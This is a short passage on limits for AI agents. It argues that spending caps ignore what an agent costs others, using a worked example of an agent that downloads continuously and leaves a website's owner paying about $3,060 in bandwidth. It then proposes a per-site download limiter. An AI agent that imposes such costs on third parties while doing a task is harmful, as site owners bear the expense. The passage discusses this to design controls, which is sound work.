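None of these limits includes what an agent costs other people. Suppose an agent downloads files continuously over a one-gigabit connection, on a machine that rents for $1 an hour. A $100 limit allows 100 hours of this, or 45 terabytes. At the price Read the Docs paid for bandwidth, the website's owner would pay about $3,060 before the agent reached its limit.

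A lower cap would reduce this damage but would also stop harmless work. A team could instead send the agent's traffic through a program that limits how much the agent can download from each site. With a limit of one gigabyte per site per day, the website's owner would pay at most seven cents a day for this agent.
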